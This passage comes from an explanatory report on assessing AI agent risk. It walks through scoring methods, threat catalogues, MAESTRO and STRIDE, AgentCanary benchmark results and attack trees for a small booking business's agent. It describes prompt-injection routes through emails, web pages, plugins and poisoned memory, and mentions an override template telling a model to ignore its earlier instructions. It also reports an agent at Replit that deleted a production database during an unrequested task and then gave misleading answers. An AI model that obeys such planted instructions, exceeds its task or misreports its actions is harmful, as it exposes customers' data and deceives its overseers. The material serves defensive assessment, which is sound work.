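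The published version has gaps, however. The Alliance's example of a high-risk system is an agent that can change access rights in a live system, with scores of 3, 2, 3 and 3. These multiply to 54, but the paper gives 48, which no combination of four scores from 1 to 3 can produce. The text also mentions a five-point scale, while the scoring table has three points. A more serious problem for assigning tiers is that the paper describes low, medium and high risk in words but gives no score cutoffs between them, so two companies could give an agent the same scores but different risk levels.

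A low score on one factor can also hide a high score on another. The Alliance's high-risk examples include a medical system that recommends treatments or doses, because clinicians might trust it blindly. Such a system might reasonably score 3 for criticality, 1 for autonomy, 2 for permission and 3 for impact, which multiply to 18 out of a possible 81. The low autonomy score is justified only if clinicians check the advice, and the danger arises when they don't. The scores are also only ranks, so a 3 for permission isn't necessarily three times as dangerous as a 1.

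The Cloud Security Alliance recommends keeping the four separate scores as well as the total, since two systems with the same total can need different remedies. A system's risk level determines how much of the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of more than 240 control objectives in 18 areas, applies to it. A low-risk system needs a core subset of the objectives, a medium-risk system needs most of them, and a high-risk system needs every relevant one.

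### Averaging the scores

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) uses a weighted average to score single actions instead of whole agents. An organisation can score actions before deploying an agent, or the agent can have each risky action scored while it works. A language model identifies the relevant dimensions, such as privacy or reversibility, and scores the action on each one from 0 to 1 in each relevant context, such as an untrusted website. When the model is uncertain, the system can request human input.

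The total for an action, called gamma, is

γ = Σ u(d) × [Σ p(c|d) × s(c,d)]

where s(c,d) is the score for dimension d in context c, p(c|d) is the weight of that context within the dimension, and u(d) is the weight of the dimension. The context weights within each dimension add up to 1. Dividing γ by the sum of the dimension weights and multiplying by 100 gives a result from 0 to 100. In the sample thresholds, the agent proceeds automatically below 30, applies safeguards between 30 and 60, and refers the action to a person above 60.

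Satta Chiris and Mishra give the example of an agent about to submit a sign-up form with a user's personal details on an untrusted site. It scores 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility, for an overall score of 0.58, or 58 out of 100. The agent therefore pauses, asks the user to confirm the email address and verifies the user's identity before submitting the form.

An average can hide an extreme score, a weakness Liu and colleagues designed ARC to avoid. Suppose the booking agent is about to email the customer list to a stranger, and AURA scores the action on ten equally weighted dimensions. Privacy and reversibility each get 1.0, the maximum, and the other eight get 0.1. The average is 0.28, which gives a result of 28, and under the sample threshold, the email would go out automatically.

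As a safeguard against this, AURA calculates the variance of the scores, σ², and an optional concentration figure, 200 × σ, which also runs from 0 to 100. For the email, the variance is about 0.13 and the concentration figure is 72, a clear sign that a few scores are much higher than the rest. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review of the outliers in such cases. The sample thresholds use only the average, though, so the organisation has to add a rule based on the concentration figure, or a simpler one that refers any action with an extreme score to a person.

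Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge that language models used for scoring can give different answers to equivalent questions, and that fully automated scoring can amount to a model assessing its own assessments. An attacker who has misled the agent might also mislead the model that scores its actions if both read the same malicious email.

The highest score is the safest of the three methods for choosing an agent's tier because it can't hide a dangerous property. It is poor for setting priorities within the top tier, where counting the 3s would help. ARC's autonomous and physical agents each have four 3s, the tool-using agent has two, and the decision support system has one. An organisation could examine them in that order and still apply the stricter controls to all of them. Multiplication is more useful for comparing the same agent before and after a change, provided the assessor keeps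 the separate scores.

### Scoring the booking agent

Liu and colleagues did not assess OpenClaw, the assistant that the booking business uses. The scores below come from applying their rubric to the deployment that Van hamme and colleagues describe, and appear in neither paper.

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | The agent acts without confirmation, but the developer can stop it |
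| Decision scope | 2 | It handles customer support and some software work |
| Temporal coupling | 2 | One database change can set off refunds and alter reports |
| Action authority | 3 | It can run any shell command and change bookings and invoices |
| System reach | 3 | It uses email, Telegram, the web and other outside services |
| Blast radius | 3 | A failure could affect the whole business and its customers |
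| Persistence | 3 | It has long-term memory |
| Reversibility | 3 | Nobody can recall a sent email or a leaked record |
| Control authority | 1 | It works alone |
| Data sensitivity | 3 | It can open every customer's record and the login to the production database |
| Aggregation risk | 3 | Its memory can combine details from different customers and sessions |
| Data egress paths | 3 | Data can leave through shell commands, email, Telegram or the browser |

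The total is 31 and the average is 2.58, which is higher than for any of ARC's seven examples. The agent's autonomy level is closest to L4, although it doesn't ask the developer to approve consequential actions, as an L4 agent would. The agent falls in Tier 3.

Another assessor could reasonably dispute three of the scores. Action authority might be 2, because the agent has no payment tool and can cause refunds only through the database. Aggregation risk might be 2 if the agent stores little about customers. Autonomy might be 3 if it answers emails while the developer is asleep. With any of these changes, the total would be between 29 and 32, and the tier would stay the same because six other dimensions would still score 3.

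The tier is just as insensitive to improvements. Van hamme and colleagues score individual risks to this deployment on a scale that goes up to 9. In their scoring, the risk of a malicious customer stealing records falls from 9 to 3 if the developer runs shell commands in a sandbox with no network access, restricts outgoing email to a list of permitted recipients and filters the links in the agent's replies. The sandbox alone leaves the risk at 9, because data can still leave by email or Telegram. A read-only database account lowers the risk of the agent corrupting bookings by mistake from 6 to 3, but the agent could then no longer change bookings itself. If the developer adopted all these measures, action authority and data egress paths might each fall to 2 on ARC, which would lower the total to 29 and leave the agent in Tier 3. To reach Tier 2, the developer would have to remove the agent's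 access to customers' records and to outside services such as email, and it could then no longer do customer support.

The CBRA score reflects the change. Before any improvements, the booking agent might score 2 for criticality, since the developer could answer the emails by hand, and 3 for each of the other factors, giving an overall score of 54. If narrower database access reduced permission to 2, the overall score would fall to 36. Without published cut-offs, the developer still couldn't say whether the agent had moved from high risk to medium.

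An agent's tier can acceptably stay the same when controls are added if the tier is used to decide how thoroughly to examine the agent. If controls lowered the tier, an organisation might check those same controls less thoroughly. ARC isn't entirely consistent about this, because it already gives credit for human oversight and restricted outputs in its scores for autonomy and data egress paths.

Some of the Tier 3 controls make little sense for a business this small. A solo developer has no board to approve the agent and may have no regulator who expects reports on it. The OCC tells examiners to consider a bank's size and complexity, and the developer can similarly scale the controls to fit the business by reviewing the agent's logs every day and paying an outsider to test it.

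## Mapping threats onto the system

The booking agent is in the top tier, so it gets a full study. The assessor goes through every process, data store and boundary crossing in the data flow diagram and lists the threats that could enter at each one. These entries become the rows of the risk map.

### How to fill in a row

Each row records where the threat enters, what could happen, who or what would cause it, what harm could follow and which control is meant to prevent it. The control entry should describe an existing control that another person could check, such as "the agent can email only the addresses on this list" rather than "email access is restricted". If there is no control, the assessor writes "none", because a blank cell could also mean that nobody looked for one.

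*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a guide to a method described below, gives seven checks for boundary crossings. The assessor asks whether the system verifies who is calling, confirms that the caller is allowed to do what it asks, checks incoming data, makes outgoing data safe for the program that receives it, encrypts the connection, limits the number of requests and keeps a log.

These checks come from ordinary software security, and an agent can pass nearly all of them and still be exposed. A genuine customer of the booking business, writing from a verified address over an encrypted connection, could attach a file with hidden instructions. Only the check on incoming data might stop the attack, and no filter catches every injection. The assessor therefore follows the customer's text beyond the crossing, from the email plugin to the model, then to the shell tool, and from there to the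 database and every outbound channel. The assessor gives each harm along the way its own row, and can later combine rows that lead to the same final harm into an attack tree, a diagram of the routes to that harm.

The weakness of this procedure is that assessors record only the threats they think of. Published catalogues help with that.

### The main catalogues

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has two lists of threats to AI agents. *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, first published in February 2025, is the longer one, and assessors cite its threats by number, from T1 to T15. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (2025) covers only the most critical risks and was written with more than 100 experts and practitioners. The table below applies definitions from a slide presentation by one of the project's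 leaders, *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), to the booking business.

| Entry | What happens | In the booking business |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text steers the agent towards a different goal | A support email makes the agent collect other customers' records |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | It deletes valid bookings after a customer tricks it into treating them as old |
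| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with more authority than the task should have | A customer's request runs under the production database login |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, plugin or other component changes what the agent does | An update to the email plugin contains harmful code |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | It downloads and runs a script because of instructions on a web page |
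| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False information in memory affects later tasks | It remembers a refund rule that a customer invented |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | Does not apply, because the agent works alone |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | Applies loosely: a wrong database entry can set off refunds and distort reports |
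| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent's explanation is convincing | The developer accepts a false assurance that a fix is safe |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | It invents a maintenance task and deletes records |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes its ten risks as "not theoretical" and names an incident for each except ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09. In one incident, EchoLeak, an attacker's email caused Microsoft's Copilot assistant to leak data without the victim clicking on anything. Experts chose the entries by consultation and from incidents, without counting how often each risk occurs, so an assessor shouldn't treat the numbering as an order of likelihood. OWASP connects the list to a separate scoring system, AIVSS, for that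 kind of estimate.

The ten entries also overlap. EchoLeak appears under goal hijack, but Copilot also misused a legitimate tool and acted with the victim's permissions, so the attack would also fit ASI02 and ASI03. An assessor who gives each entry its own row would record this one attack three times and might count it as three risks. The entries work better as questions to ask about each part of the diagram.

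Most of them also describe attackers. The exception is ASI10. Sotiropoulos's example is a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a production database during a maintenance task nobody had requested, then gave misleading answers about it. The booking agent's faulty database command is a more ordinary error, because the developer did request the task and the agent got it wrong. An assessor could file it under ASI02 or ASI10, but wouldn't think of it from reading either definition.

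MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Threat Modeling*, a guide from the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts, calls it a shared vocabulary for adversary behaviour. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's goal, such as getting in or taking data out, so it suits an assessor who has already identified an entry point and wants to describe the later stages of the attack. It has the same layout as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional systems, which makes it convenient for security teams that use ATT&CK. Because ATLAS covers attacks, it offers little help with accidents.

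NIST's catalogue is the most formal of these. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (SP 2400-102; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), which is open for comments until 18 December. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to the OECD's summary, the 2025 edition already covered prompt injection and the security of agents, and paired each category of attack with defences and their limitations. That edition was also NIST's first with an index of attacks. The new draft concentrates on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them (NIST, 2026). Two assessors who cite the same index entry know they mean the same attack, which matters when a company compares reports from several suppliers. As the title implies, the draft does not cover the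 agent's own mistakes.

*MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the benchmarking consortium MLCommons has drafted a more specialised list for agents that handle personal data. The list covers five domains, and MLCommons plans tests based on it for 2027.

A business this small could ask the Top 10 questions at each crossing, then check the longer OWASP guide for anything it missed. It would have little use for the finer distinctions in NIST's draft.

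### How thinly older frameworks cover agents

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that an organisation that follows a general AI law or standard can do without these catalogues. Eticas, which audits AI systems, compared eight categories of risk with 18 laws, standards and catalogues, and noted whether each document had a close match for anything in the category, only a weaker match, or none. Privacy had close matches in 12 of the 18, and security and misuse in 11.

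Agentic AI had close matches in five of the 18 documents: OWASP's Top 10, the Cloud Security Alliance's profile for agents, the AIUC-1 certification standard, IBM's AI Risk Atlas, and AIR 2024, a catalogue of risks taken from regulations and company policies. The EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework had weaker matches. The other 11, including the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's profile for generative AI, had none.

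Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute the gap to timing, because regulators and standards bodies take years to finish a framework, while companies adopted agents in about 18 months. They write that only frameworks from 2025 or later provide direct coverage. Their table slightly contradicts this, since it lists AIR 2024, which the text omits, as a close match.

The comparison shows which frameworks have a heading for agents, but frameworks without one can still apply to them. If the booking agent leaks customers' records, the privacy provisions of a dozen frameworks cover the leak, whether or not they mention agents. Some of the 11, such as an engineering standard devoted to algorithmic bias, were unlikely to match. Eticas's staff also did the matching by hand and call it tentative. Even so, an assessor who used only ISO/IEC 42001 would find no prompt to ask about tool misuse or an agent's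 chain of actions, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues sensibly recommend adding one of the agent-specific lists.

### MAESTRO's layers and steps

An assessor using a threat catalogue still has to work out where in the system each threat applies. MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) divides an agent system into seven layers, and the assessor looks for threats in each one. Ken Huang, who co-chairs the Cloud Security Alliance's AI safety working groups, proposed it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025).

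| Layer | Parts of the booking system | Examples of threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation model | Claude | Prompt injection, invented facts |
| 2. Data operations | Customer database, stored memory | Planted false data, theft of records |
| 3. Agent frameworks | OpenClaw's gateway, tool engine and plugins | Tool misuse, harmful code in a component |
| 4. Deployment infrastructure | The developer's workstation, the test site | Exposed credentials, an intruder moving from one machine to another |
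| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs of what the agent did | Missing or altered records that hide an action |
| 6. Security and compliance | Logins and permissions | Access that exceeds the task |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Customers, Telegram, outside services | Impersonation, misplaced trust in the agent |

*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* turns the layers into a procedure with ten phases:

1. Establish what the system does for the business, which laws apply and how much risk is acceptable.
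2. List the components, assign them to layers and draw the data flows.
3. Identify possible attackers, including insiders and agents that an attacker has already compromised.
4. Divide the system into zones of trust and check the controls wherever data crosses between them.
5. Trace each important asset from its creation to its deletion.
6. Identify threats in each layer, then threats that run across layers.
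7. Plan controls that prevent, detect, correct or deter each threat.
8. Check the source code to see whether those controls exist.
9. Decide who accepts the remaining risk and when to review it.
10. Publish the results and a plan for the repairs.

The sixth phase produces most of the risk map. In each layer, the assessor goes through OWASP's numbered threats and considers the agents' unpredictability, their autonomy, the identities they act under and their communication with other agents. The assessor then looks for chains of threats that cross layers, using seven patterns from the guide. In one pattern, a model invents a fact, the system stores it and later retrieves it, and the agent acts on it with a tool. For example, the booking agent could make up a refund policy, save it to memory and apply it to customers for weeks. An assessor who checked one component at a time might find three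 minor faults and miss how they combine.

In the seventh phase, the control column must list at least one control that prevents and one that detects each threat of high or critical severity. The assessor should flag any threat that depends on a single control.

### Does STRIDE miss the risks of agents?

Huang argues that the older methods have gaps that only a new framework can fill. STRIDE, Microsoft's six-part checklist, has no category for poisoned training data or inputs designed to fool a model, and it doesn't address how agents affect each other. LINDDUN covers only privacy, and PASTA, which simulates attacks in seven stages, gives no detailed guidance on AI. According to Huang, none of them can easily represent an agent that acts unpredictably, pursues the wrong goal or colludes with other agents.

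Lazer and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that traditional frameworks do not adequately capture collusion, cascading failures, memory poisoning and evasion of oversight. But they criticize frameworks built around the model or its life cycle, so their conclusion only partly supports Huang's on STRIDE.

STRIDE works better than this suggests when an assessor applies it to a good diagram. For example, one arrow might carry customers' emails to a booking agent. A customer might pose as someone else (spoofing) or slip instructions into the agent's input (tampering). The logs might not show whether the developer or the agent sent a reply (repudiation), and that reply might disclose other people's records (information disclosure). A flood of messages could stop the agent from answering anyone (denial of service). A customer who controls the agent gains its access to the database (elevation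 of privilege). The assessor has found the prompt injection attack using only the existing categories, provided that the diagram marks the email as text from outsiders.

Many of MAESTRO's threats are STRIDE categories applied to new components. Huang lists denial of service separately for data systems, agent frameworks, infrastructure and monitoring tools, and agent impersonation is a kind of spoofing. Much of what is new, such as poisoned training data and model theft, concerns whoever builds the model. The booking developer rents Claude and can do little about either. Huang concedes that STRIDE is a solid foundation, so the dispute is about how much to add to it.

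STRIDE's main gap is harmful mistakes. The faulty database command has the same effect as tampering, but an assessor who looks for tamperers won't find it. Assessors can also easily miss chains across components if they check one arrow at a time. They would catch much of this by also asking what happens if the agent gets a step wrong when nobody is attacking, and where the result goes next.

The layers also create difficulties. The process guide puts prompt injection in the foundation model layer because the model has the weakness, but in the booking business the attack enters through email and does its damage through the shell tool. The two MAESTRO documents also treat the sixth layer differently. The process guide puts access rules and secrets there, whereas most of Huang's threats for that layer concern AI agents that do security work, which this business doesn't have.

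Huang argues for MAESTRO using examples, but doesn't report a trial in which separate teams apply MAESTRO and STRIDE to the same system. Until someone runs one, the choice depends on the system. A company with dozens of agents that pass work to each other has good reason to do the layered analysis. AAGATE, a governance platform for agents, uses MAESTRO to map threats. For one developer with one agent, STRIDE with the two extra questions would find most of the same threats in much less time.

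### Separating the entry from the harm

Flat lists also often mix the way a threat gets in with the damage it does, a fault that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to correct in *AgentCanary*. A list that contains both "indirect prompt injection", which is a way in, and "data leak", which is a harm, can't show whether an assessor has covered every combination of entry route and harm.

AgentCanary, a set of security tests for agents, uses a grid instead. It has five entries, which the results table below defines, and seven impacts:

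- damage to local files or the availability of the system;
- exposure of data;
- contamination of the agent's memory or add-ons;
- loss of control over privileges and defences;
- network attacks and remote control;
- abuse such as fraud and spam;
- unauthorised financial transactions.

This gives 35 combinations, though Li and colleagues don't claim that all of them are equally common or feasible.

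An entry determines only how a harmful influence reaches the agent, so one entry can lead to several impacts, depending on what the attacker wants and what the agent can do. Hidden text in a customer's email could make the booking agent send out records, save a false rule to memory or change an invoice. A data leak could also start with a web page or a harmful plugin instead of an email. A filter on incoming email therefore helps with all the impacts that can start there, while a limit on outgoing messages helps with data leaks however they start.

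Memory contamination and harmful add-ons appear in the grid as both impacts and entries. Writing a false rule to memory is an impact, and the rule becomes an entry whenever the agent later reads it. An assessor should give the impact and the entry separate rows, because checking what the agent saves would address the impact, while checking what it retrieves would address the entry.

Li and colleagues wrote 496 tasks and ran them with twelve models, mainly on OpenClaw. The agents worked in isolated environments with working tools, test inboxes and simulated bank accounts, so the researchers could see what the agents changed as well as what they wrote. In one task, the user asks for a summary of an email about holidays, and hidden text in the email directs the agent to send bank statements to an outsider. The table shows the average rate of unsafe outcomes across the models.

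| Entry | Starting condition | Tasks | Unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interaction | The user asks for something harmful | 46 | 35% |
| Untrusted external content | An email, page or file contains hidden instructions | 181 | 9% |
| Compromised skill or tool | A useful add-on has harmful code hidden in its scripts | 110 | 62% |
| Persistent memory and state | The agent's memory already contains a harmful rule | 104 | 42% |
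| Intrinsic failures | Nobody attacks, but the request is vague or has irreversible effects | 55 | 41% |

The agents caused harm far more often through their own mistakes than by following hidden instructions in what they read. Even the model that did best on tasks involving such mistakes, Claude Opus 4.6, had an unsafe outcome 20% of the time.

However, the percentages don't belong in a likelihood column. Li and colleagues designed the vague requests to be difficult, and real users might seldom make them. The hidden instructions used three known templates, and an attacker who adapted to the target might do better. Changing only the wording raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's unsafe outcomes from 7%, with a template that told it to ignore its earlier instructions, to 39%, when the hidden text was presented as important. Newer models have also replaced several of the twelve.

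The scores also warrant some caution because Claude Opus 4.6 judged every run and was itself one of the models tested. It came first with 83.9 points out of 100, 14 ahead of the next model. Li and colleagues chose it because its judgements were the most stable and the closest to people's in a small pilot. It may still favour its own way of working, and a second judge from another company would have made the ranking more convincing. The differences between entries are less open to this objection because they appear across many models.

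Reading an add-on's description is a weak control, whether the agent or the developer does it. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B had an unsafe outcome in 14% of tasks when harmful instructions were visible in the description, and in 77% when they moved the instructions into the scripts that the add-on runs.

An agent may also avoid harm without recognising the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 for avoiding harm from hidden instructions but below 25 for recognising them. Li and colleagues think such agents could fail if an attacker made small changes. An assessor shouldn't write "resists prompt injection" in the control column after seeing an agent pass one test.

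Attacks that were split across several sessions, with a harmless-looking step in each, led to unsafe outcomes 51% of the time. Security add-ons for OpenClaw helped modestly and sometimes made the agent less useful. With one of them, Shield, hidden instructions led GLM-5 to unsafe outcomes 5.0% of the time instead of 9.4%, but the model completed only 85% of legitimate tasks instead of 96%. Changing the software around a model could matter more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 on OpenClaw and 43.8 on a rival, Hermes, so a test result applies only to the combination of model and software tested.

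### A risk map for the booking agent

The map below has at least one row for each of AgentCanary's five entries. The first and third rows follow scenarios from Van hamme and colleagues, and the others apply the catalogues to the same deployment.

| Where it enters | Threat | Source | Possible harm | Control today | Control to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email plugin | Hidden instructions make the agent send out other customers' records | Malicious customer | Loss of privacy, legal penalties, lost customers | Claude's own resistance to injection | List of permitted recipients; shell commands in a sandbox with no network access |
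| Web browser | Instructions on a page make the agent run a harmful command | Whoever controls the page | Stolen credentials, control of the workstation | Claude's own resistance to injection | Sandbox for shell commands; approval before the agent runs downloaded code |
| Shell tool | A routine request leads to a command that changes every booking | The agent's own error | Corrupted records, mistaken refunds, wrong reports | Backups, which help only afterwards | Database account with narrower rights; approval for bulk changes |
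| Long-term memory | The agent saves a false refund rule and applies it later | Dishonest customer or the agent's own error | Repeated losses that are hard to trace | None | Regular review of memory; a note of where each item came from |
| Plugins and skills | An update contains hidden code that copies keys and passwords | Dishonest or compromised supplier | Theft of the customer database, large bills for outside services | The developer's judgement when installing | Fixed versions; a review of the scripts before each update |
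| Telegram | Someone takes over the developer's account and gives the agent orders | Account thief | Fraudulent messages to customers, full use of the agent's access | Telegram login | Second login factor; approval of risky actions through another channel |

Each row belongs to a particular part of the system, so the developer can check it against the diagram. A complete map would have more rows. For example, a flood of emails could run up the bill for Claude, and an outage at Anthropic would leave customers without replies.

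Recording the source separately helps after an incident. The same corrupted table could result from a control incident, as NIST, NSA and CISA define the term, or from an attack, and the developer can't classify it without knowing which row it belongs to.

Today's controls fall short of MAESTRO's rule because none of them would detect an attack or an error while it was happening. The developer could start with a daily review of the agent's logs and an alert for any command that changes more than a few bookings. The alert would help with the faulty command and with an account thief who tried to wipe the database, but the developer would need a separate alert on outgoing messages to detect a customer's record being sent by email.

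## Analysing impact and likelihood

The risk map describes each possible harm in words, so the developer can't yet tell which row to deal with first. In MATRA, the method behind the booking example, Van hamme and colleagues start from the harms and give each serious one a score from 1 to 9 that combines its impact and likelihood.

### Grading the harm to each asset

The assessor takes the seven assets from the data flow diagram and considers three properties of each. Confidentiality means that only the right people can see the asset, integrity means that nobody has wrongly changed it, and availability means that it works when people need it. For each combination, the assessor asks the people who depend on the system how badly the business would suffer if the asset lost that property. They choose one of three grades:

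- Low: the disruption or loss is limited, and recovery is quick.
- Moderate: the loss is noticeable, and recovery takes effort and extra resources.
- High: the business suffers major disruption, heavy losses or serious damage to its reputation, and recovery is slow or perhaps impossible.

The grade can depend on who or what causes the loss. Van hamme and colleagues grade the exposure of the business's API keys as High if an attacker causes it and Low if it happens by accident. They consider four threat sources, each with a credible motive or cause and a way into the system: a malicious customer with little technical capability, a competitor with moderate capability, an opportunistic outsider with capability between those two levels, and accidents. Suppliers aren't among them, so an assessor would have to add a fifth source to score the harmful plugin update on the risk map.

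The assessor then writes impact scenarios, each with an asset, the property it loses and the concrete harm. The booking business has nine such scenarios.

| Asset | Property lost | Impact scenario | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| API credentials | Confidentiality | Somebody steals the keys | High |
| Messaging accounts | Integrity | The agent sends unauthorised messages to customers or contacts | High |
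| Workspace files | Confidentiality | Source code or passwords leak | High |
| Memory | Integrity | False information enters the agent's long-term memory | Moderate |
| Database | Availability | Heavy queries stop bookings and payments | High |
| Database | Confidentiality | Customers' personal details and bookings leak | High |
| Agent application | Integrity | A changed setting weakens the security controls | High |
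| Database | Integrity | Bookings or invoices become corrupted | High |
| End users | Confidentiality and integrity | Messages from the agent trick customers into giving up their passwords | High |

Van hamme and colleagues also gave a High grade to the threat of an attacker altering the workspace files, which include the product's source code. None of the nine scenarios covers this threat, so the developer should add it as a tenth.

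The impact grades also do little to rank the scenarios, because eight of the nine are the same. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that a factor with the same value for every risk does not affect their order. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on likelihood. A scale with more grades at the top could place the loss of the whole customer database above a weakened setting that nobody has yet exploited.

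### Building an attack tree

To estimate how likely a scenario is, the assessor draws an attack tree, which breaks the harm into objectives and the routes to each. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) illustrates this with a thief who wants to open a safe. The thief could pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination, and any one of these would be enough. Other branches have several requirements that must all be met. To overhear the combination, the thief must listen to the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the combination aloud.

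An analyst can assign values such as cost to the lowest branches of an attack tree and use them to calculate the value for the whole attack. In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to somebody who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the thief can hire thugs to threaten them instead. A control on one route can make an attack no harder than the next easiest route.

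MATRA's trees have four levels. The impact scenario is at the top. The objectives come next, and all of them must be met for the harm to occur. Each objective has one or more techniques that could achieve it, and each technique has one or more routes, the specific places in the system being assessed where it could work. For example, indirect prompt injection is a technique, and a support email with hidden instructions is a route. The assessor finds techniques in the published threat catalogues and routes in the data flow diagram, and leaves out combinations that the system doesn't allow.

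Each scenario in the booking business has two objectives. An attacker has to redirect the agent, and then either get the data out, to leak records, or make the agent carry out an unauthorised change, to corrupt them. Accidents have the same structure, except that unexpected behaviour by the model replaces the attacker's manipulation.

Schneier warns that an analyst can always forget an attack, and recommends having someone else extend the tree. Van hamme and colleagues accept that their trees are only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues. They argue that the structure makes gaps easy to find, since an assessor who learns of a new technique can see at once which objectives it serves. This works for missing techniques, but it wouldn't have revealed the missing scenario about altered source code, because trees are only built for scenarios that someone has already written.

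### From routes to a score

The assessor makes two judgements about each route an attacker could use. The first, "capability fit", compares the attacker's capability with the skill the route requires. It is High when the attacker can easily manage the route and Low when the route is well beyond them. The second is the chance that the route would succeed given the existing controls, which is High if there are none. The following table combines the two judgements into a likelihood.

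| Capability fit | Low chance of success | Moderate chance of success | High chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

For accidents there is no attacker to judge, so the assessor estimates how likely the event is to happen on its own.

The assessor then works up the tree:

Likelihood of an objective = the highest likelihood among its routes

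Likelihood of the scenario = the lowest likelihood among its objectives

Risk = likelihood × impact

The analysis uses the highest likelihood among the routes because an attacker will probably take the easiest one. It uses the lowest likelihood among the objectives because the harm requires all of them, so the whole attack is no more likely than its least likely objective. For the last step, Low counts as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3.

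| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 (moderate) | 6 (high) | 9 (very high) |
| Moderate | 2 (low) | 4 (moderate) | 6 (high) |
| Low | 1 (very low) | 2 (low) | 3 (moderate) |

### A customer who wants other people's records

Van hamme and colleagues examine one scenario most closely, in which a malicious customer's email makes the agent send out other people's records. The attacker's first objective is to redirect the agent, and its likelihood is High because the agent has to read support email. The second is to get the records out, which could happen through a command that contacts an outside server, an outgoing email or a link in one of the agent's Telegram replies. At least one of these routes is rated High, so the second objective is High too. The impact is High because leaking personal data has legal consequences, and the risk is 9.

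With the sandbox on and its network access cut off, shell commands can no longer contact outside servers. The risk stays at 9 because the highest likelihood among the remaining exits is still High.

If the developer also limits whom the agent can email and filters the links in its replies, all the exits drop to Low. The customer can still redirect the agent, but the lower of the two objectives is now Low, so the risk falls to 3.

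The rating of 3 may be wrong, because the attacker is a customer and a support agent has to be able to email customers. If the list of permitted recipients includes all customers, the agent could still send the stolen records to the attacker. The developer would also have to restrict the agent to the email sender's own records, or check each reply for other people's details.

The score also depends on a judgement about skill. Under the combination table, a route that this customer could use with little skill has a High fit, so it stays at Moderate even with effective controls, and the scenario would score 6. A score of 3 is possible only if every exit takes at least moderate skill, which is hard to reconcile with Van hamme and colleagues' remark that the attack needs no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message.

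### A scenario with no attacker

The same method works for the faulty database command on the risk map. In the full scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent leaves out the payment condition, so it also cancels paid bookings of that age.

Here the model has to make the mistake and the command has to take effect. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of the mistake as Moderate and that of the command taking effect as High, because the agent can write to the database without restriction. The overall likelihood is the lower of the two, Moderate, which combines with a High impact to give a risk of 6. If the developer gives the agent a read-only database role, the model may still make the mistake, but the command will fail, so the likelihood drops to Low and the risk to 3.

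Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having the database hold each change until a person confirms it, which would still let the agent reschedule bookings. They don't score this control.

The published instructions leave room for careful assessors to score the same mistake 4, 6 or 9. The combination table would turn a Moderate chance of a mistake with no controls into a High likelihood, making the risk 9. Van hamme and colleagues depart from the table for accidents by capping the likelihood at Moderate, which gives 6. This is sensible, since a lack of controls doesn't make the model err more often. They originally graded the harm from accidental corruption of the database as Moderate, but the scenario uses the highest grade for any source, which is the High they gave to attackers. With the grade for accidents, the risk would be 4, and the read-only role would lower it to 2.

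The table below adds a third scenario, in which a competitor makes the agent overload the database by planting instructions on a web page the agent reads.

| Scenario and source | Controls | Agent misbehaves | Harmful step succeeds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records leak (malicious customer) | Default | High | High | 9 |
| | Sandbox | High | High | 9 |
| | Sandbox, restricted email and cleaned replies | High | Low | 3 |
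| Bookings go offline (competitor) | Default | High | High | 9 |
| | Limits on the time, cost and number of queries | High | Low | 3 |
| Bookings become corrupted (agent's own error) | Default | Moderate | High | 6 |
| | Read-only database role | Moderate | Low | 3 |

None of these controls makes the agent less likely to misbehave. The sandbox doesn't help with either database scenario, because the agent needs the database to do its work. All three scenarios also end at 3, the lowest score a High-impact scenario can get, so the developer can't use the scores to tell which is now best controlled.

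### Testing the rule with probabilities

The rule for combining likelihood grades takes the lower of the two, which can overstate the likelihood that an attack achieves both of its objectives. For example, if the objectives are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, the probability of achieving both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The rule gives 0.5, twice the correct figure.

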